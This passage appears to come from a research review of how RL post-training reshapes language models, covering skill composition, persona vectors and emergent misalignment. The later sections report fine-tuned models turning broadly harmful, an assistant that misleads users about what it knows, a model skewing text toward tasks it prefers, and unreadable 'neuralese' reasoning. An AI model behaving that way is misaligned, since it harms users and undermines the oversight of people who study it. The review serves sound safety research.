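A simple example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model can solve 80 of 100 problems, each with a 5% chance per attempt, and the trained model can solve only 70, each with a 90% chance. At k = 1, the base model scores 4% and the trained model 63%. At k = 128, they score 80% and 70%. Training has made the model more reliable on most problems, but it can no longer solve a few that it could before. The policy gradient would cause this kind of loss when correct solutions are rare.

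With many attempts, a model may also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems on which a model was right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. In programming, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is nearly impossible, they again found no advantage for the trained model at large k. They also found that the base models would plausibly have written the trained models' solutions. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve, as expected when training no longer depends on the model's own samples.

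This is good evidence for selection among whole solutions on these benchmarks, but pass@k provides little evidence about components. A base model that sometimes solves a problem has sufficient components to solve it, but the trained model could still have formed a second mechanism for some of the steps. A low score also does not show that components are missing. If a model took the right first step only once in 100,000 attempts, it would score about 1% at k = 1,024, even if it always finished the solution correctly from there. The backtracking direction in Llama's base model is a real example of a feature that the trained model inherited even though it had no visible effect on the base model's behaviour.

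Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, studied selection more directly by controlling which strategies a model knew. Their task is arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols, which change from problem to problem. Depending on the problem, the model must either find the result from a starting value and a list of operations, or find the starting value when given the result.

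The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct two strategies. The forward strategy applies the operations in order, which suits problems that ask for the result. The backward strategy undoes them from the end, which suits problems with an unknown start. Either can in principle solve both kinds of problem, but the mismatched one requires building an equation and solving it. One set of models learned only the forward strategy, another only the backward one, and a third learned both, assigned at random. The supervised examples had two to five operations, and reinforcement learning then used problems with six to nine. The table shows accuracy on these longer problems before and after reinforcement learning.

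| Strategy taught | All problems | Find the result | Find the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% → 58.3% | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 24.5% → 50.8% | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 47.0% → 95.7% | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

Models that knew both strategies learned within about 40 steps which one to use for which problem. Models that knew only one levelled off near 50 to 60% accuracy, and none developed the other. On problems that did not suit their strategy, they stayed at 11 or 12%, not much above the 9% expected from guessing among eleven symbols, so reinforcement learning had few valid solutions to strengthen.

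Reinforcement learning also improved a strategy that models already had. The backward-only models had no other strategy to select, but their scores rose from 39% to 96% on problems suited to working backward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy improvement. It required training on harder problems than the supervised examples. When reinforcement learning used problems with two to five operations, the single-strategy models became slightly worse at longer ones.

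The training set-up also made it harder to form new components. It used LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, and penalised the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. Results were similar with a stronger penalty and with 16 samples per problem, but the researchers did not report a run without either restriction.

### Composing known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine steps it knows only separately. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or reversing the order, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function on its own. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that apply one function to the output of another, without showing the definitions,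 and rewarded only correct final answers.

The researchers trained a model on combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of others. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although the model had never trained on more than two nested functions. Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy on those to about 90%, but accuracy on three or more nested functions stayed near zero.

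On problems with one or two functions, the base model's pass@k caught up with the trained model's as k increased, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. With five functions, the trained model's lead instead grew from 4 percentage points at k = 1 to about 25 at k = 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found only selection because they used problems that base models could already solve.

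They then used another language model to classify the models' errors on problems with three functions. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting and evaluated only one function, and more than a third got the structure of the composition wrong. After training on two-function problems, no answers ignored the nesting, and most of the remaining errors came from getting an individual function wrong. Judged by its behaviour, the model had learned to recombine skills it already had.

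Reinforcement learning on nested string functions also improved performance on Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined arithmetically to reach a target. A model that had separately learned the basic skills for Countdown solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Training on nested functions raised this to 35%, while training on single functions raised it only to 20%. A model without the Countdown skills failed completely. This suggests that the model had learned something general about combining steps, which may be a new component. It could equally be an old procedure that the model had learned to use more often, since Llama's pretraining data must have included a great deal of nested code.

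Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, distinguished longer solutions from new arrangements of steps. They also used Countdown, and described each solution by its pattern, such as A/B + C for 9/3 + 1. They removed this pattern, and every four-number pattern that extends it, from the training puzzles of Qwen2.5-1.5B. After reinforcement learning on the other patterns, the model solved puzzles using the missing ones. It mastered A/B + C first and its extensions later, as one would expect if it built the larger patterns from the smaller one.

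The base model could already write all the missing patterns, but it rarely used them on the puzzles they would solve, even with a very large number of attempts. Reinforcement learning thus taught the model *when* to use a pattern more than it taught the pattern itself. Park and colleagues consider pass@k too coarse to show this, and say their results are compatible with both selection and discovery.

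They also found that some arrangements are harder to learn than others with the same number of steps. For puzzles whose solution divides one expression by another, the 1.5-billion-weight model's success rate depended on where the complicated part came:

- When each side combined two numbers, as in (A + B)/(C − D), 88% of its attempts at such patterns were correct.
- When the left side combined three numbers, 77% were.
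- When the right side combined three numbers, as in A/(B − C/D), 61% were.

In the last case, the model has to write "A/" before working out the expression that follows. This resembles the problem with facts stored too late in a transformer. Models trained with supervision learned the patterns in a different order, so the difficulty seems to come partly from reinforcement learning. A model that has to find its own solutions will mostly find, and then strengthen, the combinations that are easiest to write from left to right.

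Other experiments confirm that practising skills separately is a poor way to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning on pairs of mathematical skills. Models often scored above 69% on each skill but still failed when a problem needed both. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to perform operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list. Training on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences of them, whereas training on sequences improved both. The gap was widest when a problem split into branches whose results had to be merged. On these problems, the models performed the separate operations almost perfectly, but the whole-problem accuracy of those trained only on single operations soon fell to near zero as the problems grew longer.

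Part of this gap comes from accumulated mistakes. A model that performs each operation correctly 95% of the time will complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time, even if it combines them perfectly. This doesn't explain the gap in Yuan and colleagues' models, most of which did not treat the task as one that required combining operations.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* proposes that reinforcement learning helps with unfamiliar problems by recombining modules for individual reasoning steps. This theory can explain the results on composition, but it is not evidence that trained networks contain such modules, because it assumes that they generate the reasoning.

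### Why the results on composition conflict

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested composition by chaining several finite-field problems together, so that solving each one required the answer to the one before. Reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy on chains of three to five if the supervised examples included chains of two. Without any such examples, it produced no improvement, although the model could solve the separate problems. The researchers say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

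In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand reached a similar conclusion with a different task. They had models with 4 to 32 billion weights write programs from 119 basic operations on grids. A handful of supervised examples that no shortcut could solve taught the models composition, while ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts did not help. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations. Some of these models were larger than Yuan and colleagues' Llama, so size alone probably doesn't explain the conflict.

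Qu's explanation is that the outcome depends on two properties of the model before reinforcement learning. One is whether it can carry out the primitives, the constituent skills of a solution, in isolation. The other is how often it samples a complete solution. Together they give three regimes:

- **Amplification:** the model has the primitives and sometimes samples full solutions, so reinforcement learning makes those solutions more frequent.
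- **Composition-limited:** the model has the primitives but almost never samples a full solution.
- **Acquisition-limited:** at least one primitive is missing, and the model probably needs other training first.

The boundaries between these regimes are not sharp, and they shift with the number of samples that training can use. Yue and colleagues' benchmarks belong mostly to the amplification regime. The composition experiments start closer to the composition-limited regime, where the model almost never combines the needed skills and learning depends on whether it does so often enough to earn some reward.

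Yuan and colleagues' model apparently had enough early successes to learn from. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 5% of problems with three functions, and at that rate 56% of groups of 16 samples contain a success. It was then trained on easier problems, with two functions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained on chains of three to five from the start, with 8 samples per problem. Suppose, for illustration, that both models passed a result correctly from one step to the next 2% of the time and made no other mistakes. A two-function problem has one such handover, so 28% of groups of 16 would contain a success. A chain of three has two handovers, so 0.3% of groups of 8 would contain one.

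Another disadvantage of the finite-field task is that it has only eleven possible answers. A model that guesses will be right about 9% of the time, and 53% of groups of 8 guesses will contain at least one correct answer. If the model truly solved a chain in 1 of 1,000 attempts, about 99% of its rewards would go to guesses, so the training signal from real solutions would be weak and noisy. The answers in Yuan and colleagues' task are strings of letters, which are much harder to guess. To test whether these differences explain the conflict, one could start the finite-field model on chains of two and reward it only when every intermediate result is correct.

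Qu ran an experiment of roughly this kind on three small models. The two operations act on a string of five digits: one rotates the string by one place, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Composed problems apply two to four operations and include both kinds. The models' supervised training before reinforcement learning differed in whether it covered rotation alone or both operations, and in whether it included 0, 100 or 300 composed examples. During reinforcement learning, an attempt earned the reward only if every intermediate string was correct. The table shows the average success rate per attempt on new composed problems, before and after reinforcement learning.

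| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, 100 composed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, 300 composed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, 100 composed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
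| Both operations, 300 composed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Models that had learned both operations performed each one almost perfectly, but they solved no composed problems in 9,600 attempts before reinforcement learning. The two Qwen models did not improve even with reinforcement learning, so mastering the individual operations was not enough. A hundred composed examples gave these models some early successes, and reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy by 27 to 43 percentage points.

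Gemma did improve without composed examples. Qu later found in its training records that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. That could be as few as one success in 21,000 attempts, which is much closer to the rare end of Qu's opening contrast than the common end. After training, Gemma solved an average of 47.6% of problems with one attempt at each and only 50.0% with 64. It must therefore have succeeded almost every time on some problems, or in some of the three training runs, and almost never in the rest. When successes in training are as rare as Gemma's were, luck in the early samples may decide whether a model learns to compose.

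The table also contains evidence for reuse that has little to do with rewards. The models in the third and last rows saw the same number of composed examples, but only those in the last row had learned to add three beforehand. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3 solved 75.1% of composed problems with that earlier skill and 0.3% without it. The simplest explanation is that the composed examples taught the model to connect two existing skills, which takes fewer examples than also having to learn one of them. But the models in the last row also had more training on digit strings in general, and nobody looked inside them for a shared component.

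After 300 composed examples, the models in the third row sometimes added three correctly in the middle of a longer solution, but they almost always failed when asked to do it on its own. A behavioural test of a primitive in isolation can therefore miss a component that works only in certain contexts.

An experiment on three small models can't settle the general question. Its operations are trivial, and every solution has known steps, which is rarely true of mathematics or programming. The finding that reinforcement learning needs some early successes is unsurprising because it follows almost directly from the policy gradient. Qu concedes that the experiment does not establish whether measuring primitives predicts the outcome better than measuring the rate of full solutions. The explanation for Gemma also came after the result. The experiment does show that when two models have mastered the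 same primitives, reinforcement learning can teach one model to combine them but not the other, which is enough to make the conflicting results compatible.

### Evidence for new skills

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning produces something new comes from a study in which researchers knew everything the model had learned before reinforcement learning. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the correct final string. After this training, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with many more attempts.

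Because the researchers could check every rewrite, they could follow how this happened. Training first made the model more reliable at applying individual rules. The model then began to combine the rules into larger steps. Some collapsed a sequence of rewrites into one, and others carried out several independent rewrites at once. The model reused the valid larger steps in other problems until it had a stable set of them.

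The researchers compared this with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model writes many answers and then trains on the correct ones as supervised examples. Rejection fine-tuning improved quickly and then levelled off. Both methods explored, but rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid shortcuts, while reinforcement learning concentrated on valid, reusable steps. Yuan and colleagues had found a similar gap, with rejection fine-tuning never exceeding 2.6% on three nested functions. A likely reason is that rejection fine-tuning discards wrong answers, whereas reinforcement learning makes them less probable. Reinforcement learning would therefore discourage an invalid shortcut that occasionally gives the right answer but is usually wrong.

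The same thing happened in a pretrained language model, Qwen3-4B, which Abdulsalam and colleagues trained to simplify logical circuits. In 16 attempts, the trained model found valid compressed solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. The larger steps also worked with new variables and in a type of problem that had never required them during training. Selection among ready-made solutions is a poor explanation for these results, although the starting model's low success rate doesn't show that it was unable to produce the compressed solutions.

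When the researchers varied pretraining, new strategies emerged only if it had organised the simple rules into procedures that reinforcement learning could compress. At the level of skills, these strategies are new but made from existing parts, so the result supports recombination as much as novelty.

Two other lines of work suggest that the usual training sequence makes reinforcement learning look more conservative than it has to be. Qu, Bansal and others (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to models that were still partway through pretraining. This could raise accuracy for both single and multiple attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning tended to concentrate the model on fewer solutions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who saw no new strategies in their runs of up to 1,000 steps, cite *ProRL*, a 2025 study of much longer training, as a case where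 new reasoning abilities seem to emerge. If they do, part of the evidence for pure selection may come from stopping training early. Higher pass@k after longer training would still not show whether the model had formed new components or had connected old ones in ways that short training does not reach.

Studying the compressed steps could help answer this question. When a model writes out three similar rewrites, it can use the same weights for each. When it goes straight to the result, it may need additional components, just as transformers appeared to need a second copy of their facts to answer two-step questions without writing the intermediate name. Researchers could remove the components that perform a single rewrite and test whether the model can still perform the compressed step. If it can, it has formed a separate mechanism for a skill that it first built by combining existing skills.

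## Personas and emergent misalignment as test cases

Marks and colleagues use the reuse claim to support a view of AI assistants, such as Claude and ChatGPT, that they call the persona selection model. A base model has to predict what many different people and fictional characters would write next, so it learns to simulate them. A persona is a simulated character with its own traits and aims. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mainly refines one persona, the Assistant, and that an assistant's goal-directed behaviour therefore probably comes from the machinery that simulated characters in pretraining.

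### From simulated characters to assistants

The argument starts with pretraining, where a model needs a flexible way of simulating agents to predict characters with many different goals and circumstances. Post-training consists almost entirely of conversations between a user and an assistant, and it rewards answers that a helpful, knowledgeable and ethical person might give. If training also favours existing mechanisms over new ones, the easiest way to produce those answers is to adjust a persona that the model can already simulate.

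There is good behavioural evidence that base models simulate agents. For example, when the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a story about a man whose former colleague wants him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, it had him give her a lukewarm reference. Writing this requires some representation of what the man wants and what he would do to get it. But a few sentences of fiction involve much less planning than a coding task that lasts for hours, and stories seldom describe every step a character takes. Simulated characters could supply an assistant's aims and manner without supplying all of its competence.

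Whether post-training rewards persona-like behaviour depends on the tasks. Marks and colleagues say that assistants might become less persona-like if developers trained them in very unfamiliar settings, such as interpreting industrial sensors or genomic data, or running equipment in hundreds of factories. They also expect that far more post-training would give networks more chance to form goal-directed machinery of their own. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that the persona view predicted behaviour less well that year, but they did not measure this.

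Strong reinforcement learning raises another objection, because rewarding only the final answer does nothing to keep the reasoning before it close to what a person would write. Training would strengthen a private notation, which researchers call neuralese, if it led to more correct answers, just as it strengthened compressed steps in the string-rewriting experiments. Networks trained from random weights can also develop goal-directed play with no human character to imitate. According to Marks and colleagues, the persona view predicts readable reasoning only if the model treats that reasoning as the Assistant's own thoughts, and it is unclear whether models do. Unreadable reasoning would be evidence against personas as its source, but weaker evidence against reuse in general, since a compressed step can still consist of existing components.

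Even with a strong bias towards reuse, an assistant's planning and goals might not come from any persona. Pretraining also teaches a model to continue chess games and computer programs, and an assistant might plan with mechanisms from those tasks without simulating anyone. A network could also combine old personas to serve a goal that none of them has. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Post-training rewards knowledgeable answers, but also rewards denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate Alice in general and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The assistant would then mislead its users even though neither character lies and the switch is the only new component.

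Post-training can also affect text outside the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in the user's voice announcing a coin flip between two tasks, one the model tends to choose and one it tends to avoid. The message broke off just before the result. The model filled in the side that led to the favoured task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across many variants, while the base model typically gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's traits may have spread to other text, or the wider network may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations are enough to choose between such explanations.

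### Persona features before and after post-training

If an assistant is built on personas, the features that represent its character should already exist in the base model. In 2025, Runjin Chen and others introduced a way to find such features, called persona vectors. The method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The model answers questions under instructions to show the trait, then under instructions to show its opposite. The vector is the difference between the mean activations in the two cases, as with the backtracking direction, and steering with it strengthens or weakens the trait. Marks and colleagues point out that the same vectors mediate changes of character caused by prompts and by fine-tuning. They also note that the vector for "evil" breaks down into more specific features, such as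 insults and psychological manipulation, which are active on pretraining text about those things.

Chen and others worked with models that had already been through post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the vectors at 17 stages in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Base models are not trained to follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex as evil or harmless and asked what Alex would do if, say, he found a neighbour's lost wallet. They could extract a vector after 0.22% of pretraining. The representation may have formed earlier, but the model's text before that point was too incoherent or did not express the trait, so they could not extract a vector from it.

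Vectors from the base model also steered the finished assistant. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so the directions changed a great deal but kept their effect. "Evil" reached its full steering strength early, while "humorous" had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. In a second model, Apertus-8B, most vectors transferred to the post-trained version, but "evil" vectors from before the model had trained on 13 trillion words and word pieces had almost no effect on it. These results are good evidence that post-training often preserves the effect of persona directions from pretraining, but weaker evidence that the assistant relies on those directions when nobody is steering it.

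In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked where the Assistant lies among other personas. They had three models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, recorded the mean activation for each role, and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default Assistant was close to the consultant end. They define the Assistant axis as the difference between the default Assistant's activation and the average role's activation. Pushing a model away from the Assistant along this axis made it more likely to claim another identity.

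A similar structure exists before post-training. When the base version of Gemma 2 27B was given role-play written by its post-trained version, the main directions of variation in the two models were nearly identical. This shows that the base model could already distinguish the roles, but it doesn't show that the model would have produced an Assistant, because it was only processing existing text. Steering provides better evidence, because moving base models along the axis mainly encouraged helpful human characters, such as consultants and coaches, and discouraged spiritual ones. Post-training therefore seems to have adapted a direction for a certain kind of helpful person to represent an AI assistant.

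Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model harmful across many subjects, provides a further test. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to recommend crimes and praise dictators in reply to unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when the prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone cannot explain it.

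In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the features responsible for emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, then ranked the features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning on bad advice. They steered with each of the top 1,000 and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine represent sarcasm.

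Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in narrow fields, it became broadly misaligned, and some of its written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy persona". They suggest that training may have used a representation the model already had, because a reward carries little information. That is plausible, but they built their dictionary of features from pretraining text, so it was poorly suited to finding new features. The toxic persona also cannot be the whole explanation, because no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature.

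Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or return a misaligned model to nearly its original rate of misalignment. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Such a search can suggest where a feature came from, but changing the pretraining data is a better test. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Cameron Tice and others in which more descriptions of badly behaved AI in the pretraining data made the assistant behave worse, and more descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

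### Broad and narrow solutions

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) uses emergent misalignment to measure inductive bias. A model trained only on bad medical advice can fit the data by giving bad advice only about medicine or by giving harmful answers about everything. Nothing in the data favours the broad solution, and experts surveyed beforehand did not predict it.

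With 6,000 examples, ordinary fine-tuning led to bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The researchers first tried to confine the bad advice to medicine by mixing in good advice on other subjects. Broad misalignment still appeared when only a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice. It disappeared when they cut that share to about a twelfth, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

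A penalty on changes in behaviour outside medicine worked better. GPT-4o rewrote each medical example as a similar one in another field, such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. Training then minimised

L_medical + λ · D,

where L_medical is the loss on the bad medical advice and λ is the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on the rewritten examples. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones. So the network could represent the narrow solution and perform the task with it about as well.

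With a weaker penalty, the model sometimes seemed misaligned only on medicine, but it became misaligned on other subjects too when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned parameters. It had learned the general solution, but too weakly to affect its answers on those subjects. The researchers therefore compared only narrow solutions that stayed narrow when scaled up.

They made the comparison for three kinds of fine-tuning, each applied to layer 24 of a 48-layer model: a single vector added to the activations, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA. They defined efficiency as the ability to reach a low loss with a small parameter norm (the overall size of the fine-tuned parameters). To measure it, they scaled each solution by a range of factors and recorded the training loss at each norm. This measure is close to weight cost, because the norm of an added vector or LoRA reflects how far fine-tuning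 has moved the network from its starting point.

Stability was a matter of how slowly the training loss rose when the researchers disturbed the solution. They replaced the fine-tuned parameters x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y has the same length as x, this turns the parameters in a new direction without changing their size. For example, at ε = 0.3, x′ still has a cosine of 0.95 with x.

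| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice on medical questions | About 60% | Up to 65% |
| Misaligned answers to general questions | About 40% | 0% |
| Norm at which training loss is lowest | Smaller | Usually larger |
| Training loss at that norm | Lower | Higher |
| Rise in loss at a given noise level | Smaller | Larger |
| Further training without the penalty | – | Returns to the general solution |

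The general solution was more efficient and more stable in all three kinds of fine-tuning. When the researchers started from narrow solutions, removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical data, both the model with the added vector and the LoRA models became broadly misaligned again. Ordinary training therefore doesn't keep a model at the narrow solution, even if the model has already reached it.

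The one way to get a narrow solution without a penalty was to train repeatedly on very few examples, about four for a rank-1 LoRA and 15 to 25 for rank 32. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin, so they had probably learned something more peculiar than a rule about medicine.

### Simpler rules or older components

Two biases could explain these results. Training might favour a general rule over a conditional one, whether or not the network already has a component for it. Or it might favour existing components, and the one for harmful behaviour happens to be general.

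A general rule can have a lower loss than a narrow one because it has no condition to get wrong. Suppose a model assigns each training answer a probability of 0.9 when it gives bad advice and 0.001 when it gives good advice. The general solution always gives bad advice, so its loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The narrow solution gives bad advice only on medical questions, so it must first identify them. If it misclassifies 2% of the training questions as non-medical, its average loss is 0.98 × 0.11 + 0.02 × 6.91, or about 0.24. This explanation would apply equally to a network without persona features.

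The narrow solution may also reuse old components. A chat model can already recognise medical questions, so fine-tuning could connect its feature for medicine to a feature for harmful characters. In the bit-counting example, the general solution would then need one pointer, while the narrow solution would need two pointers and a connection. Both solutions would reuse components, and the efficiency measurement would only show that connecting two components is less efficient than strengthening one.

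The two biases make different predictions about what researchers should find before fine-tuning and what should happen when they interfere with it:

| Test | Bias towards general rules only | Bias towards existing components |
|---|---|---|
| Compare loss at equal norm | General solution does better | General solution does better |
| Look for the general direction before fine-tuning | It need not exist | It exists and affects behaviour |
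| Block that direction during fine-tuning | Another general solution can form | Broad misalignment is weaker or absent |
| Offer an old component that fits only the training data | The network learns the general rule | The network uses the old component |

Soligo and colleagues report that fine-tuning on different datasets led to the same direction for general misalignment, and that this direction is more influential in the pretraining distribution than the narrow one. The general solution also changed the model's predictions about twice as much as the narrow one, even on medical questions. Reuse would explain the general direction's efficiency if pretraining had connected it to many later parts of the network, because a small change along it would then have a large effect. However, a correlation between influence and efficiency does not prove this explanation.

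Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether emergent misalignment depends on an existing component by blocking that component. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. Since only the description changed, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf did this in four unrelated fields, including code and medicine, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. These sets of directions had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 expected for random sets.

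Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice while removing this shared set of directions from its activations at every step. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero. Removing random directions instead left it at 27.5%. When Nadaf added the shared directions to the original model, which had never seen the harmful training data, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. This is the most direct evidence that emergent misalignment depends on something the network had before fine-tuning. If training favoured general rules regardless of the available components, it might have formed another general solution.

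But the blocked model did not learn the narrow task either, and its score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, in which case neither solution could form. The random directions also carried a different amount of the network's activity than the removed ones. Because Nadaf started from a post-trained model, the experiment does not establish that pretraining formed the directions. The persona vectors in OLMo-3 make that more likely, but they come from a different model.

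When Nadaf removed the directions from a model that was already misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. The rest may depend on other components, or removal may work less well at that stage. In a separate test, Nadaf kept the directions in the activations but prevented weight updates along them. Broad misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Fine-tuning can evidently use the old directions through other changes to the weights.

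Other attempts to block the old component had mixed results. In one study Nadaf cites, a model trained with a penalty on a trait's direction learned to represent the trait along other directions. In another, misalignment returned on a second pass through the data despite a penalty on the features linked to it. These results suggest that training can find another general solution when the usual one is penalized but not removed. However, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) also removed persona directions during fine-tuning, in models of two other sizes, and misalignment fell in both.

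Jain and colleagues' letter-counting experiment covers the last test in the table. Instead of learning to count b's, their model kept counting a's and added one, so it used the old component rather than the general rule. The transformer was small and had little training in counting b's, but a similar experiment with a language model would separate the two biases better than further measurements of emergent misalignment, where the old component is also the general rule.

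### Replications, exceptions and other explanations

Emergent misalignment is less common than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they repeated the training with different random seeds, only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently. Larger models were more susceptible. Gradient descent therefore does not always favour the broad solution. There could still be a general bias towards reuse, since smaller models might have weaker persona features, or the narrow solution might be easier for them to learn.

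Schreiber and Goldstein found that broad misalignment appeared late, when the models had almost finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early eliminated it and kept 93% of task performance on average. This timing is also a problem for the idea that fine-tuning used the persona because existing pathways learn faster, since broad misalignment should then have appeared early. Both the late onset and the return to the general solution after Soligo and colleagues removed their penalty fit better with a difference in where training ends up than with a difference in learning speed.

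A persona feature can become more active before the model's answers change. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the examples were bad, although the models' misalignment scores were still zero. A model that starts misbehaving late in training may therefore have started using the persona earlier. Measuring both the feature and progress on the narrow task throughout a single training run would show which increased first.

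Nadaf's fine-tuning runs did not reproduce the finding that describing insecure code as educational reduces misalignment. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when the same code was framed as educational. The expected difference appeared only in the gradients. The first training step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the educational version, and did so for 69% of the groups of test questions. But a first step on harmless conversations was even more closely aligned with that change than a step on insecure code. Much of the early movement is therefore unrelated to inferring a bad character.

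This leaves room for another explanation, which Nadaf calls the accumulation account. Updates that help with the narrow task may also affect unrelated behaviour because both depend on the same weights, with no persona involved. In one comparison, training on bad data from four fields raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2, and training on a matched mixture of harmless data raised it by 115.2. Yet the model trained on harmless data gave misaligned answers only 1.0% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the model trained on bad data. General drift may explain most of the rise in log-probability, but it does not explain the misaligned answers.

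Features of the training data that have little to do with harm can also affect how quickly a model appears to realign. In the experiments for *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in answer length. When lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. The paper also reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. Wang and colleagues had realigned GPT-4o with only 120 examples of secure code. Such a fast recovery is weaker evidence that the old Assistant was still intact unless researchers control for differences like answer length.

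A misaligned model does not always behave like one consistent character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. Others gave harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. The second pattern is hard to explain as a complete switch to a villain persona, although the network could be simulating a liar or using only some of a villain's features.

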